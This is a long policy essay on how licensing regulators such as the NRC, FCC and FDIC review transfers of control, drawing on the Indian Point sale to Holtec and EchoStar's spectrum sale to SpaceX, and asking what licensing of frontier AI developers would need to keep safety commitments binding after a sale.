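# Regulator approval of license transfers and changes in control, and what an AI equivalent would need

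## Why a sale can shed promises, and how a license prevents it

In the United States, a company needs a government license by law to run a nuclear reactor, transmit on most radio frequencies or operate a bank. The agency that grants the license can attach duties to it. Congress has also given regulators the power to stop the sale of these businesses to unsuitable buyers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides on reactors, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on radio licenses and the federal banking agencies on banks. This power helps determine whether the old owner's duties also bind the new one. Developers of advanced AI have made many public promises about safety, and they are also bought and sold, but they hold no license of this kind.

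### What a buyer takes on

Alder, an invented company, has trained a powerful AI model. It announces on its website that outside experts will test every new version before release, that it will guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) heavily against theft, and that it will hold back any version that could seriously help someone build a weapon. It also signs a contract that gives a testing institute a month with each version. Two years later, Alder runs short of money and sells the weights, the training data and the computers to another company, Birch, for cash. Birch, which has made no promises to anyone, hires most of Alder's engineers and releases the next version untested.

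It is hard to say who has broken a promise, because Alder promised to test its new versions and no longer has any, while Birch promised nothing. Whether the law helps depends mostly on the form of the sale.

Alder and Birch chose an asset sale, in which the buyer picks what it wants and the seller keeps the rest, including its debts. In American law, the buyer is generally not responsible for the seller's liabilities, a rule the Wisconsin Court of Appeals has stated in a case about an ordinary contract. The law firm Freshfields advises that, for this reason, a buyer is often better off purchasing a company's assets than all of its stock. Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements* lists four exceptions: the buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the liabilities; the deal was in substance a merger; the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller; or the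 deal was meant to defraud the seller's creditors. Courts can use these exceptions to hold a buyer liable for ordinary contract debts as well as claims over defective products, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, although Texas has abolished the merger and continuation exceptions by statute.

So the testing institute might have a case against Birch if it could show that Birch is Alder under a new name, but a cash sale to an unrelated company makes that difficult. The institute could sue Alder instead, but Alder has only money to give, and the institute wanted access to the model. People who only read Alder's website are in a weaker position than the institute. A published promise that no contract, court or regulator has made binding was probably never a liability of Alder's, so there is nothing to transfer to Birch under the exceptions.

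A merger preserves obligations much better. Under the Delaware statute, as printed in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), all "debts, liabilities and duties" of both companies attach to the one that survives, as though it had taken them on itself, so the institute would keep its contract.

In a share sale, Birch buys Alder's stock. Alder remains the same legal person and keeps all its legal obligations, including its contracts and debts. But Birch now picks the board, and the board can take down the web page that lists Alder's voluntary promises. Those promises are therefore little safer in a share sale than in an asset sale.

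A clause forbidding Alder to assign the contract might not have protected the institute. Such clauses are common, and a change of owner does not always trigger them. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche Diagnostics*, a private technology license prohibited assignment "by operation of law", and the dispute was over whether a reverse triangular merger breached that clause. Gibson Dunn (2011) define this as a deal in which a subsidiary of the buyer merges into the target company and the target survives as the buyer's subsidiary. In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery thought that such a merger might sometimes trigger a clause like this, and refused to dismiss the case. Two years later Vice Chancellor Parsons ruled that the clause did not apply, as Gallardo reported in *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (2013). The company that held the license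 before the merger still held it afterwards, so it had assigned nothing. The law firm BakerHostetler noted that this was the first Delaware ruling on the question and that it confirmed deal lawyers' long-held assumption that a reverse triangular merger works like a purchase of stock.

A well-advised institute can write a clause that explicitly covers a change in control, which occurs when a new person or group gains the power to direct the company. But someone has to think of the clause when the contract is drafted, and the public cannot write one because it has no contract with Alder.

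### The four steps

A government license can deal with both the asset sale that leaves duties behind and the share sale that brings in an owner who doesn't care for them. It does so in four steps:

1. The activity is unlawful without a license.
2. The license cannot pass to a new holder, and its holder cannot pass to a new owner, without going through the regulator.
3. The regulator tests the new owner and may add conditions, which are duties that it imposes as terms of its approval and can enforce afterwards.
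4. A breach puts the license at risk, or the owner's hold on the company.

Suppose Alder had needed a license to develop and run its model, and the license contained its three promises. Birch could still buy the weights and the computers, but it could not lawfully run the model without either Alder's license, including the duties in it, or a new one. It would have to apply to the same regulator for either. If Birch bought Alder's stock instead, Alder would keep the license, and the second step would cover the change of owner.

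The other three steps depend on the first. If the activity is lawful without a license, a rule against transferring the license doesn't constrain a buyer, because the buyer doesn't need one. Birch would leave the license with Alder, just as it left the contract. Buyers answer a regulator's questions and accept its conditions because they need its approval. A company that could lawfully proceed without approval would withdraw its application at the first condition it disliked. The threat to revoke a license also deters only a company that would have to stop work if it lost the license.

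In banking, the permission itself can be worth buying. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many state banks, describes "stripped charters" in its staff manual, *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019). These are banks that have disposed of nearly all their business but still have a charter and federal deposit insurance. Buyers have purchased these shells to start new banks in them instead of applying for a new charter and insurance. They wanted the shell for its permissions, unlike the buyer in the Alder example, who wanted the business and left the shell. In 2006, Congress gave the banking agencies more time to study a buyer's plans and let them refuse a deal over the bank's future prospects. According to the manual, stripped charters were one of the reasons for the change.

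Governments can review a buyer even when no license is involved. Antitrust authorities can challenge mergers in industries that need no license, and a legislature could write a similar law about safety. Reviewers could use such a law to block a bad buyer, but they would have no standing set of duties to transfer to a buyer they approved, so they would have to negotiate new duties with each deal.

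### Direct and indirect transfers

In a direct transfer, the license passes to a new holder. In an indirect transfer, the same company keeps the license, but control of that company passes to someone else. The FCC calls these "assignment" and "transfer of control". NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers* gives the creation of a holding company above an existing licensee as an example of an indirect transfer. A buyer of assets who wants the seller's license needs a direct transfer. A share sale or a reverse triangular merger produces an indirect one.

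The argument that succeeded in *Meso Scale* would not work under the nuclear and radio rules, because both cover transfers of control. The NRC's regulation forbids anyone to transfer a reactor license "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control of the license" unless the Commission consents in writing. The passage of the Communications Act that the FCC quotes to companies planning a merger covers "transfer of control of any corporation holding such permit or license". Rules like these need a definition of control. For banks, control means the power to direct management or policies, or to vote 25 percent of any class of voting stock, and in some cases the FDIC presumes control from 10 percent.

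### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Regulators also differ in how much they can do about a sale. Under a consent regime, a transaction may not close until the regulator approves it, so the regulator can block a deal simply by not acting. The NRC and the FCC both work this way, and the FCC must also find that the transfer will serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

Under a non-objection regime, a transaction may close once a set period has passed without the regulator disapproving it. Someone who wants to take control of a bank under the Change in Bank Control Act must give at least 60 days' notice. The agency can extend the period, but if it lets the time run out, the transaction is automatically approved, according to the FDIC's manual. The FCC has to find that a transfer is good for the public before approving it, whereas the FDIC has to find a statutory reason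 to refuse, such as the buyer's finances, competence or integrity. This difference matters a lot when an agency has too few staff, because delay under a non-objection regime helps the buyer.

A filing rule requires a company to tell the regulator about a transaction but gives the regulator no power to stop it. For example, New York's new AI law requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement when their ownership changes. A rule that allows notice after a change in control is not necessarily a filing rule, because the regulator may still have the power to disapprove. A person who inherits a controlling stake in a bank may notify the FDIC up to 90 days afterwards, but must give up control if the FDIC disapproves.

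### Old duties and new conditions

Duties already in a license continue by default. A new holder takes the license as it stands, and an indirect transfer leaves the text unchanged. This explains why the NRC's review of a nuclear license transfer can be narrow. Its staff mostly check whether the new licensee will have the money to run the plant and eventually dismantle it, and the agency says that plant personnel, procedures and policies are typically not part of a transfer. The safety duties are already in the license, and they stay there even if the reviewers never mention them.

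Conditions added at approval have no such default. The regulator has to think of them, needs the legal power to impose them, and may have to bargain for them. FDIC staff, for instance, should get the buyer's written agreement to any non-standard condition before sending the approval up for signature. If the staff overlook a risk at this stage, the buyer has no obligation to address it.

The default preserves only what the license requires, which may be less than what the old owner did. If a plant owner paid for more inspections than the rules required, the new holder has no duty to keep paying for them. The new holder can also ask the regulator to amend the license after the sale.

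### Where AI developers stand

An AI company's closest equivalent to a list of safety duties is its safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A framework typically sets out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023. Most frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which are legally binding only if a regulator, court or contract makes them so.

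Some states have since turned part of this into law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. Frontier developers train the most capable models, which New York defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and large ones had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a New York framework must also cover outside evaluation, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Birch were a large frontier developer, it would have to follow its own framework,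 but these laws would not require it to adopt Alder's.

As of early December 2026, no US body licenses frontier developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, set up a voluntary scheme under which the government may get up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement (Alston & Bird, 2026). According to a commentary in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

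Critics argue, with some reason, that the word "voluntary" is misleading. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When it lifted the controls less than three weeks later, the Commerce Secretary said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as reported in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) takes much the same view from the other side of politics. The framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted in *The Many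 Open Questions* (2026). Voluntary or not, this process covers the release of particular models and doesn't give a developer a license whose duties a buyer would have to take over.

Congress has not filled the gap. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes a bill that would require developers to obtain federal permits, and Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters modeled on those of national banks. Her plan was still only a framework in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The White House has settled on self-regulation, and leading companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If Birch made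 its offer for Alder today, antitrust lawyers might take an interest, but no licensing agency would ask whether Birch meant to keep testing the model.

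## Selling a closed nuclear plant: the NRC and Indian Point

Indian Point is a nuclear plant with three reactors on the Hudson River in Westchester County, New York. Its last working reactor shut down at the end of April 2021. In May the owner, Entergy, sold the site to Holtec International, which makes storage casks for nuclear fuel and dismantles closed plants. Holtec would take the reactors apart and look after their radioactive fuel for decades, paying for this mostly out of some $2 billion that came with the site. A closed plant earns nothing, and almost every duty attached to Indian Point was a cost to its new owner, so the sale is a good test of whether a license can keep an owner to its duties.

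### The consent rule

The NRC's power to withhold consent comes from section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, "Inalienability of Licenses", and from the regulation that implements it, 10 CFR 50.80. The wording in eCFR's *Transfer of licenses* covers involuntary transfers, so a creditor who takes over a bankrupt owner's plant needs consent, as a buyer does. It also covers "any right" under the license, so an owner cannot keep the license and let someone else run the reactor without consent.

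The buyer must give the NRC as much information about its identity, skills and finances as a company applying for its first license would. The NRC then decides whether the buyer is qualified and whether the transfer complies with the law and NRC rules and orders. If so, it must approve the transfer. Unlike the FCC, it need not find that the deal serves the public interest. A state that would prefer a different owner therefore has little basis to object unless it can show that the buyer is unqualified. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, the agency reviewed more than 115 transfer applications between its 1999 approval of the sale of a Three Mile Island reactor and January 2020.

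Congress and President Trump have since pressed the NRC to license reactors faster, Congress through the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Trump through Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations. As of mid-July 2026, neither had changed the consent rule, which was last amended in 2007. eCFR's *Procedures for Hearings on License Transfer Applications* shows one amendment from 2026, to the provision on public notice, which now lists licenses issued under Part 53, a new set of reactor rules.

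### What the NRC checks

The NRC staff assess whether the new owner has the technical skill to run the plant safely. How closely they look depends on how much of the existing workforce and organization will change. Technical skill is rarely a problem in an indirect transfer.

The NRC reviews a buyer's finances under 10 CFR 50.33(f). An electric utility generally passes without further examination. Any other buyer has to show where its revenue will come from, and NRC staff compare that revenue with five years of projected operating costs. The buyer of a permanently closed plant has no power generation to fund, so it has to show instead that it can pay for dismantling the plant and managing the fuel. 10 CFR 50.75 sets out the acceptable ways of securing the dismantling money.

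The staff also look for foreign control, which 10 CFR 50.38 restricts. When British Energy owned half of AmerGen, the company that bought the Three Mile Island reactor, the NRC required a plan that left safety decisions to the American half-owner and to US citizens. The ADVANCE Act relaxed this restriction for owners from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, provided the NRC finds no threat to security or public safety.

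The NRC does no environmental review of an ordinary license transfer. A transfer does not let the new holder run the plant in any way the old holder could not, so the Commission, the body of up to five members that heads the agency, expects no new environmental effects. It gave this reasoning in its Indian Point decision, which New York attached to its later court challenge, State of New York's *Petition for Review* (2021).

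Anyone may comment on an application, but comments are not part of the record on which the NRC bases its decision. Getting a hearing is much harder, because a person, group or government must show that the transfer could harm them and raise at least one admissible "contention", meaning a specific dispute, backed by facts or expert opinion, with the application. At the end of their review, the staff issue an order approving or denying the transfer, and they can attach conditions to an approval.

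### Money that passes with the plant

A reactor has stopped earning money by the time it must be dismantled, and its owner may be unable to pay for the work. The NRC therefore requires owners to provide for the cost in advance. Holtec chose prepayment, which places the money in a trust fund outside the licensee's administrative control and separate from its other assets. Owners can also use a surety bond, a letter of credit, insurance or a guarantee from a parent company.

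A licensee may withdraw trust money only for decommissioning, which the NRC defines as removing a site safely from service and reducing its radioactivity until the license can end. The definition excludes storing spent fuel and restoring the land after the radioactive work is finished. The trust funds held about $67 billion for operating reactors and $11.7 billion for reactors in decommissioning at the end of 2022, according to the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2024).

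When a nuclear plant is sold, its decommissioning fund can go with it. Entergy's *License Transfer Request for Indian Point Approved by NRC* describes the transfer of the plant with its trusts and decommissioning liability. Most of the money in the trusts had come from fees that electricity customers paid over the plant's working life. EchoStar's sale of radio licenses also involved setting money aside, in an escrow account, and an AI regulator could use the same approach.

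### What the NRC approved

The staff approved the transfer on November 23, 2020, in an order published as NRC's *In the Matter of Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc* (2020). The deal combined an indirect transfer with a direct one. In the indirect transfer, a Holtec subsidiary bought the parent companies of the two Entergy companies that owned the reactors. The two owners remained in place but were renamed Holtec Indian Point 2 (for Units 1 and 2) and Holtec Indian Point 3. In the direct transfer, the authority to run the site passed from Entergy's operating company to Holtec Decommissioning International (HDI).

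HDI estimated that the work would cost about $2.3 billion. The trusts held about $2.1 billion in October 2019, but HDI assumed they would grow 2 percent a year faster than inflation, and it expected that growth to cover the shortfall and leave $263 million.

A third of the estimate was for work the trusts could not normally pay for: $632 million for managing spent fuel and $133 million for restoring the site. HDI asked for an exemption from the spending rule, saying that otherwise it would have to use other money and wait until the licenses ended to recover it from the trusts. The staff granted the exemption on the same day they approved the transfer. They also let HDI withdraw money for these purposes without notifying the NRC beforehand. The exemption would apply only to the Holtec companies, and only once the sale closed.

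Holtec could also expect to recover the cost of storing spent fuel. The Department of Energy had failed to remove spent fuel from nuclear plants as it had contracted to do, and the right to claim the resulting storage costs passed to Holtec's companies. They could pay for storage out of the trusts and then collect the same costs from the government. Neither the transfer order nor the Commission's later decision required them to return the proceeds to the trusts. At Vermont Yankee, another closed plant, the NRC had granted a similar exemption on the condition that the licensee return part of such proceeds to the trust.

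The conditions on the Indian Point transfer were modest. Holtec had to confirm, at least two business days before closing, that the owners would sign an agreement to pay HDI's costs. Its companies had to show proof of insurance. The Commission could still rescind or change the approval after any hearing, and the approval would lapse if the sale did not close within a year. The conditions included no minimum balance for the trusts and no guarantee from Holtec International.

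### The dispute over the estimate

New York State, three local government bodies and Riverkeeper, an environmental group, had asked for hearings in February 2020. The state mainly argued that the money would run out. Its experts counted at least 258 spills of petroleum and other fluids at Indian Point, 65 of which the state had been unable to investigate or clean up completely. They expected HDI to find more contamination once it removed the buildings, as had happened at plants in Maine and Connecticut. They also doubted that HDI could cut up each reactor vessel and its internal parts in a year, since it had allowed three years at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, where the job should have been easier. When markets fell in March 2020, the state added that the trusts might have lost more than $210 million.

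The Commission rejected all the hearing requests on January 15, 2021. It applied a test from an earlier case, under which an estimate needs only plausible assumptions, even when there is a real chance that events will turn out worse than forecast. It held that the possibility of more contamination, without figures for its extent and cost, did not make HDI's estimate implausible. HDI had also added 18 percent to its estimate for surprises, in line with estimates at other plants. HDI's market assumptions only had to be plausible when it submitted them, in December 2019.

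Commissioner Jeff Baran dissented in part. He thought the majority had made it too hard to get a hearing and had settled factual questions that a hearing should have examined. He pointed out that HDI had not disclosed the assumptions behind its 18 percent, and that the NRC's generic formula adds 25 percent. Baran seems right. The Commission faulted New York for not estimating the cost of contamination that nobody had yet measured, while its rules did not require HDI to finish surveying the site until shortly before the end of the project.

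New York also lost its challenge to the exemption. The companies argued that the exemption was a separate matter from the transfer, but the Commission disagreed because the exemption could not take effect unless the NRC approved the transfer. HDI had filed its exemption request on the same day New York filed its petition, and the Commission accepted that the state could not have challenged a document it had not seen. It ruled against New York because the state did not amend its petition afterwards.

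### Approval before the hearing requests

The NRC staff approved the transfer 53 days before the Commission ruled, and told the Commission and the parties so in NRC's *Notification*. This followed the eCFR text, under which the staff are expected to act promptly while a hearing is pending and opponents have five days to ask the Commission to suspend the approval. Riverkeeper had asked the Commission in early November to decide its request first. The Commission later said it would have refused, because transfers are usually urgent and do not change the technical rules for running a plant.

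The Commission can still undo an approval in this system. At Indian Point the order of events probably made little practical difference, because the Commission ruled about four months before the sale could close. The sale had to wait until the last reactor had shut down and workers had removed its fuel. Opponents of an earlier sale, which included Indian Point's Unit 3, were in a weaker position. The Commission granted them a hearing in 2000, after the staff had approved the transfers and the companies had closed the deal, and it left the approvals in place after the hearing. A regulator that finds a problem after a sale has closed has to undo the sale or fix the problem with the new owner in place.

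### What New York obtained by settlement

New York challenged the NRC's decisions in a federal appeals court a week after the Commission's ruling. The state also had some influence over the sale through its Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Entergy and Holtec had asked that commission to disclaim jurisdiction over the sale or else approve it, and the request was still pending in November 2020, according to Real Estate In-Depth's *NRC Approves License Transfer of Indian Point Energy Center*.

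The state and the companies settled in April 2021, and the Public Service Commission approved the terms the following month. Holtec agreed to keep at least $400 million in the trusts for ten years and to return to them half of what it recovered from the Department of Energy for storing fuel. New York had asked the NRC for a condition on these recoveries, without success. The settlement added protections that the licensing review had left out, but only because the companies also wanted something from the state.

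### Did the duties follow the plant?

Under the NRC order, HDI took responsibility for complying with NRC regulations and with the plant's existing licensing basis, including regulatory commitments in force on the day of closing. It could change those commitments later, but only through the NRC's usual procedures. The companies also asked the NRC to delete some license conditions whose obligations would end with the transfer, so the license's wording did not stay exactly the same.

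The NRC soon cited the new owner, Holtec, for breaking the rule on trust money. Zambito, writing for the Gannett newspapers, reported that Holtec had spent $63,000 of Indian Point's trust money on sponsoring baseball and softball teams, a golf outing and a high school fashion show, and that the agency told it to pay the money back. An NRC inspection report on Indian Point also records a spending violation for which the agency used its discretion under a policy on violations found because of earlier enforcement.

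Holtec had similar trouble at two other plants. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, it spent about $84,000 on a chamber of commerce, a Thanksgiving celebration and local parades, according to The Boston Globe's *Federal regulators issue citation to company behind the Pilgrim nuclear facility* (2024). WMUK's *An NRC report finds Holtec misused decommissioning funds at Palisades* (2024) reported that the company misspent $57,000 at that Michigan plant, mostly toward restarting the reactor that the fund was supposed to help dismantle. Holtec said it had restored the money with interest.

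These sums are tiny compared with the trusts, and none of them threatened the cleanup, but they are evidence that the NRC was holding a buyer to a duty it had inherited. NRC OIG counted four cases of misused decommissioning money across the industry in 2023 and 2024, all of which NRC inspectors had found during routine work. Outsiders have a harder time raising such problems. When three groups sought a hearing on Holtec's alleged misuse of the Palisades fund in December 2023, the Commission refused and sent the complaint to its enforcement staff, according to an NRC letter. The latest inspection at Indian Point, reported in NRC's *Indian Point Energy Center* (2026), found no violations of more than minor significance.

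Obligations outside the NRC license were less secure, because they could survive the sale without anyone setting aside money to perform them. Con Edison had sold Units 1 and 2 to Entergy two decades earlier, and the State of New York said that the sale contract and the state orders approving it set cleanup duties that HDI had not budgeted for. A state engineer said that a condition of Entergy's 2001 license transfer required "greenfield conditions", meaning land restored for new uses. New York also wanted the radiation dose from contaminated soil limited to 10 millirem a year, while HDI had assumed the NRC's limit of 25. The Commission did not cancel any of these duties. It held that their scope was uncertain, that other proceedings would probably have to settle it, and that HDI's estimate could leave them out for the time being.

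### A buyer with little besides the fund

The local governments' more basic worry was that Indian Point's new owners could use up the trusts' money, declare bankruptcy and abandon the site. The owners were limited-liability companies with almost no assets besides the trusts, and a parent company is not normally responsible for such a company's debts.

The Commission replied that nobody had offered facts to show this was likely, or explained why a limited-liability company would be more prone to bankruptcy. It relied mostly on continuing oversight. Each year the licensee must report what it has spent, what remains in the trusts and how much work is left. If the money falls short of the estimated cost, the licensee has to provide more security. The NRC could also add license conditions, make the owners pledge their claims against the Department of Energy, or revoke the exemption. Even if the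 work stopped, the license and the duty to keep the site safe would remain in force.

This is a good answer to the fear that a shortfall would go unnoticed, but a weaker one to the question of who would pay. An order to provide more financial security binds the licensees, but a company with no other money can't comply. Money from claims against the government would help, but it arrives over decades. A guarantee from Holtec International would have dealt with the problem more directly, and the NRC accepts such guarantees. The local governments asked for extra security of this kind, but the Commission refused because they had not shown that overruns were reasonably likely.

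Entergy had already owned the reactors through limited-liability companies, which Holtec bought and renamed, so the sale did not introduce limited liability. The risk comes from having a closed plant, a fixed fund and a parent that has guaranteed nothing all at once, and that could happen without a sale.

The corporate structure did narrow the review in another way. Riverkeeper wanted the NRC to consider Holtec International's record. In 2010 the inspector general of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had reported that a TVA employee received more than $50,000 for helping Holtec win a contract. Holtec was temporarily banned from contracts as a result, and it failed to mention the ban when it applied to New Jersey for tax credits. It called the omission inadvertent. The Commission held that the conduct of the parent and its chief executive had no direct link to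 the qualifications of the companies that would hold the licenses, and Riverkeeper had alleged nothing against those companies' own officers or directors. A new subsidiary is hard to challenge on its character because it has almost no history of its own, even if its parent has a long record.

Riverkeeper had also cited a 2018 case in which Holtec changed the design of a fuel canister without the required NRC approval. The Commission treated this as a mistake that Holtec had promptly corrected. In an inspection that ended in December 2025, the NRC identified a violation at Indian Point that stemmed from a failure to follow the same design-change rule, again for a Holtec canister. This makes the parent's record look more relevant than the Commission allowed, though it does not prove that the company was unfit to hold the license.

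The trusts have held up reasonably well. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* (2026), which Holtec Decommissioning International (HDI) sends to the NRC each year.

| Reactor | In trust, end of 2025 | Estimated cost still to come | Planned spending, 2025 | Actual spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 643 | 628 | 37 | 57 |
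| Unit 2 | 498 | 556 | 69 | 93 |
| Unit 3 | 421 | 520 | 35 | 68 |
| Total | 1,562 | 1,704 | 141 | 218 |

HDI has spent about $1.3 billion since the transfer, but the trusts still hold nearly $1.6 billion, presumably because of investment gains. The 2020 market fall did not do the lasting damage New York feared. HDI reports that it meets the NRC's funding requirements and needs no additional security. As in 2019, though, the trusts hold less than the remaining work will cost, and the plan depends on the trusts growing 2 percent a year after inflation.

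Spending in 2025 was about 55 percent over plan. HDI attributes this partly to removing some waste early, which should reduce later bills, and partly to labor, supplies and utility charges, which may not reduce them. New York's doubts about the schedule look sound. HDI originally expected to finish the main radioactive cleanup within fifteen years of the transfer, or by about 2036, but its spending tables now show heavy dismantling costs until 2041. In March 2026 it was still cutting up the internal parts of the Unit 2 reactor and planned to return to Unit 3 afterwards.

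Unit 2's trust has little room for extra costs. Holtec Decommissioning International (HDI) earlier projected a surplus of only $17.8 million, based on balances at the end of 2023. The 2026 report projects $50 million left over when the work ends in 2062. But because money overspent now also loses decades of assumed growth, an extra $24 million of costs in 2026 would eliminate that surplus on HDI's assumptions. Unit 2 went over its 2025 budget by about that much.

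## Moving radio licenses: the FCC and EchoStar's sale to SpaceX

Opponents of EchoStar's radio license sales worried that the seller would keep too much money, unlike at Indian Point, where the concern was whether the buyer would have enough. EchoStar, a satellite, television and mobile phone company, had agreed to sell some of its licenses to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and others to AT&T, for a total of $42.6 billion. Meanwhile, one of its subsidiaries had stopped paying firms that had helped build its mobile network, which the FCC had required as a condition of holding licenses. In May 2026 the FCC approved both sales on the condition that EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for those firms in case they won in court or settled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026).

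### The public-interest test

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act sets the FCC's public-interest test for radio station licenses, which permit transmission on particular frequencies. Section 214(a) bars carriers, such as telephone companies, from acquiring or operating a line without a certificate that the public convenience and necessity require it, and the FCC applies this rule to sales of whole carriers. Buying a phone company that also holds radio licenses can need approval under both sections. EchoStar and SpaceX applied under section 310(d).

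The FCC has a settled test for whether a deal is in the public interest, which its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX sale follows. Staff first check that the deal breaks no statute or rule and that the buyer is qualified. They judge the buyer as if it were applying for a new license, on its citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. Then they look for harms, especially to competition. If they find none, or if conditions would fix the ones they find, they consider the deal's benefits.

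The companies must prove those benefits by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the benefits are more likely than not. A benefit counts only if it depends on the deal and the FCC can verify it, and the agency may discount benefits far in the future. In principle, doubt counts against the companies, because the FCC must send the application to a hearing if it cannot conclude that the deal serves the public interest or if an important fact is in dispute.

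A hearing can take so long that the companies abandon their deal. In 2002 the FCC sent EchoStar's planned merger with Hughes, the owner of DirecTV, to a hearing. The Justice Department also sued to block the merger, and the companies called it off that December.

Section 310(d) forbids the FCC from considering whether the public would gain more if the license went to someone other than the proposed buyer. The FCC can therefore reject SpaceX, but not on the grounds that it would prefer another buyer, such as Verizon.

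The Act sets no binding deadline for a decision. The FCC aims to rule on large transactions within 180 days of issuing a public notice, but the target is informal, and staff can pause the count. The FCC approved the sale to SpaceX 224 days after its first public notice, or 168 days after a second notice, which it issued when the companies added more licenses to the deal.

### When a boardroom fight is a transfer

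Companies often move licenses internally without changing who ultimately controls them. The Act exempts a transfer from the slower procedure if it involves no "substantial change in ownership or control". These transfers, called pro forma, still need the FCC's consent, but opponents have less opportunity to fight them.

Under the rules in force in 1985, a broadcaster planning a substantial change filed a long form. The FCC then gave public notice and waited 30 days for petitions against the transfer. These petitions could lead to a hearing. A company moving a license to a wholly owned subsidiary could file a short form and avoid these steps.

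The difference mattered to Storer Communications, a broadcaster, when a group of shareholders with 5.3 percent of the stock or its votes began a proxy contest in March 1985. They asked the other shareholders for their votes to replace the board, and planned to sell the company's assets and distribute the money. They thought the FCC had no say in an election by existing shareholders, but they sent it a completed short form just in case. Storer replied that the board controlled the company, so replacing the board would transfer control and require the long form.

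FCC staff agreed with the shareholders that there was no transfer. The Commission itself disagreed with both sides. It reasoned that a board has working control of a company, so electing a new one would transfer control. But it did not consider the change substantial, because no shares or voting rights would change hands. The shareholders could remove the new board if they disliked it, and selling the company's assets would require a two-thirds vote and a long-form application to the FCC. The Commission therefore settled on a short form with extra questions about the nominees' citizenship, their other media interests and any findings against them for offenses such as fraud or discrimination.

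The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this compromise in *Storer Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985). Nobody had challenged the finding that a new board meant a transfer of control, so the court ruled only on the procedure. It accepted the FCC's concern that a long review would protect incumbent directors, since shareholders often begin a proxy contest only weeks before the vote. The court also declined to make share ownership the only test, leaving open the possibility of a substantial change in control without a change in share ownership.

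As the D.C. Circuit more or less acknowledged, the decision has the awkward consequence that a company can replace its entire leadership without any review, provided that it doesn't change the whole board at once. If several directors retire over a year, the company need only report the changes in an annual filing. It can also replace the executives who run it from day to day without asking the FCC.

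The court deferred heavily to the FCC's reading of the law under *Chevron*, a precedent that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. The Supreme Court said earlier decisions based on *Chevron* still stand, but a court facing a new question about what counts as "substantial" would now have to decide for itself.

### How EchoStar came to sell

EchoStar's obligations began with T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, which reduced the number of national mobile networks from four to three. To replace Sprint, the government turned to DISH, a satellite television company that is now part of EchoStar. DISH agreed in 2019 to buy Boost Mobile, a prepaid phone brand, from Sprint, and told the FCC that it would build a new nationwide 5G network. In exchange, it wanted more time to put its existing licenses to use. In September 2020, the FCC made these commitments conditions of the licenses. DISH also promised not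 to sell one group of licenses for six years without the FCC's approval, although the sale of any license already required that approval.

DISH leased space on towers, installed radios and hired contractors. But FCC Chairman Brendan Carr came to believe that EchoStar was wasting its frequencies, and the agency opened inquiries. EchoStar began missing interest payments in May 2025 and announced the sales that August and September. Broadband Breakfast reported that EchoStar later told a federal court it had been instructed to sell or have its licenses revoked. If so, the FCC demanded a sale and then had to decide whether the resulting sale was good for the public.

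SpaceX wanted the frequencies for satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones. It was buying about 65 megahertz of spectrum and already leased 10 megahertz from T-Mobile for the same purpose.

### Two steps and one approval

The companies split the sale into two steps. EchoStar's subsidiaries first assign the licenses to a Nevada trust whose only beneficiary is SpaceX and whose trustee belongs to the Bank of New York Mellon group. The trust then assigns them to SpaceX on or about November 30, 2027. The companies said they needed this time to obtain approvals abroad and to move existing operations out of the bands in an orderly way.

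Both steps are direct transfers that need the FCC's consent. The companies asked for the two approvals together, arguing that the second step was "practically speaking, pro forma" because the trust would hold the licenses for SpaceX all along. The FCC agreed to consider the transaction as a whole. Its rules normally give companies 180 days to complete an approved transfer, so it also had to waive that deadline for the second step.

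This is sensible, since two full reviews of the same buyer would waste everyone's time. But it means the FCC judged SpaceX more than eighteen months before SpaceX was due to receive the licenses. The company was changing quickly. It bought xAI, an AI developer, in February 2026, and by June it had filed to sell shares to the public. A new controlling owner of SpaceX would need separate consent from the FCC, but other changes in the business would not reopen the approval.

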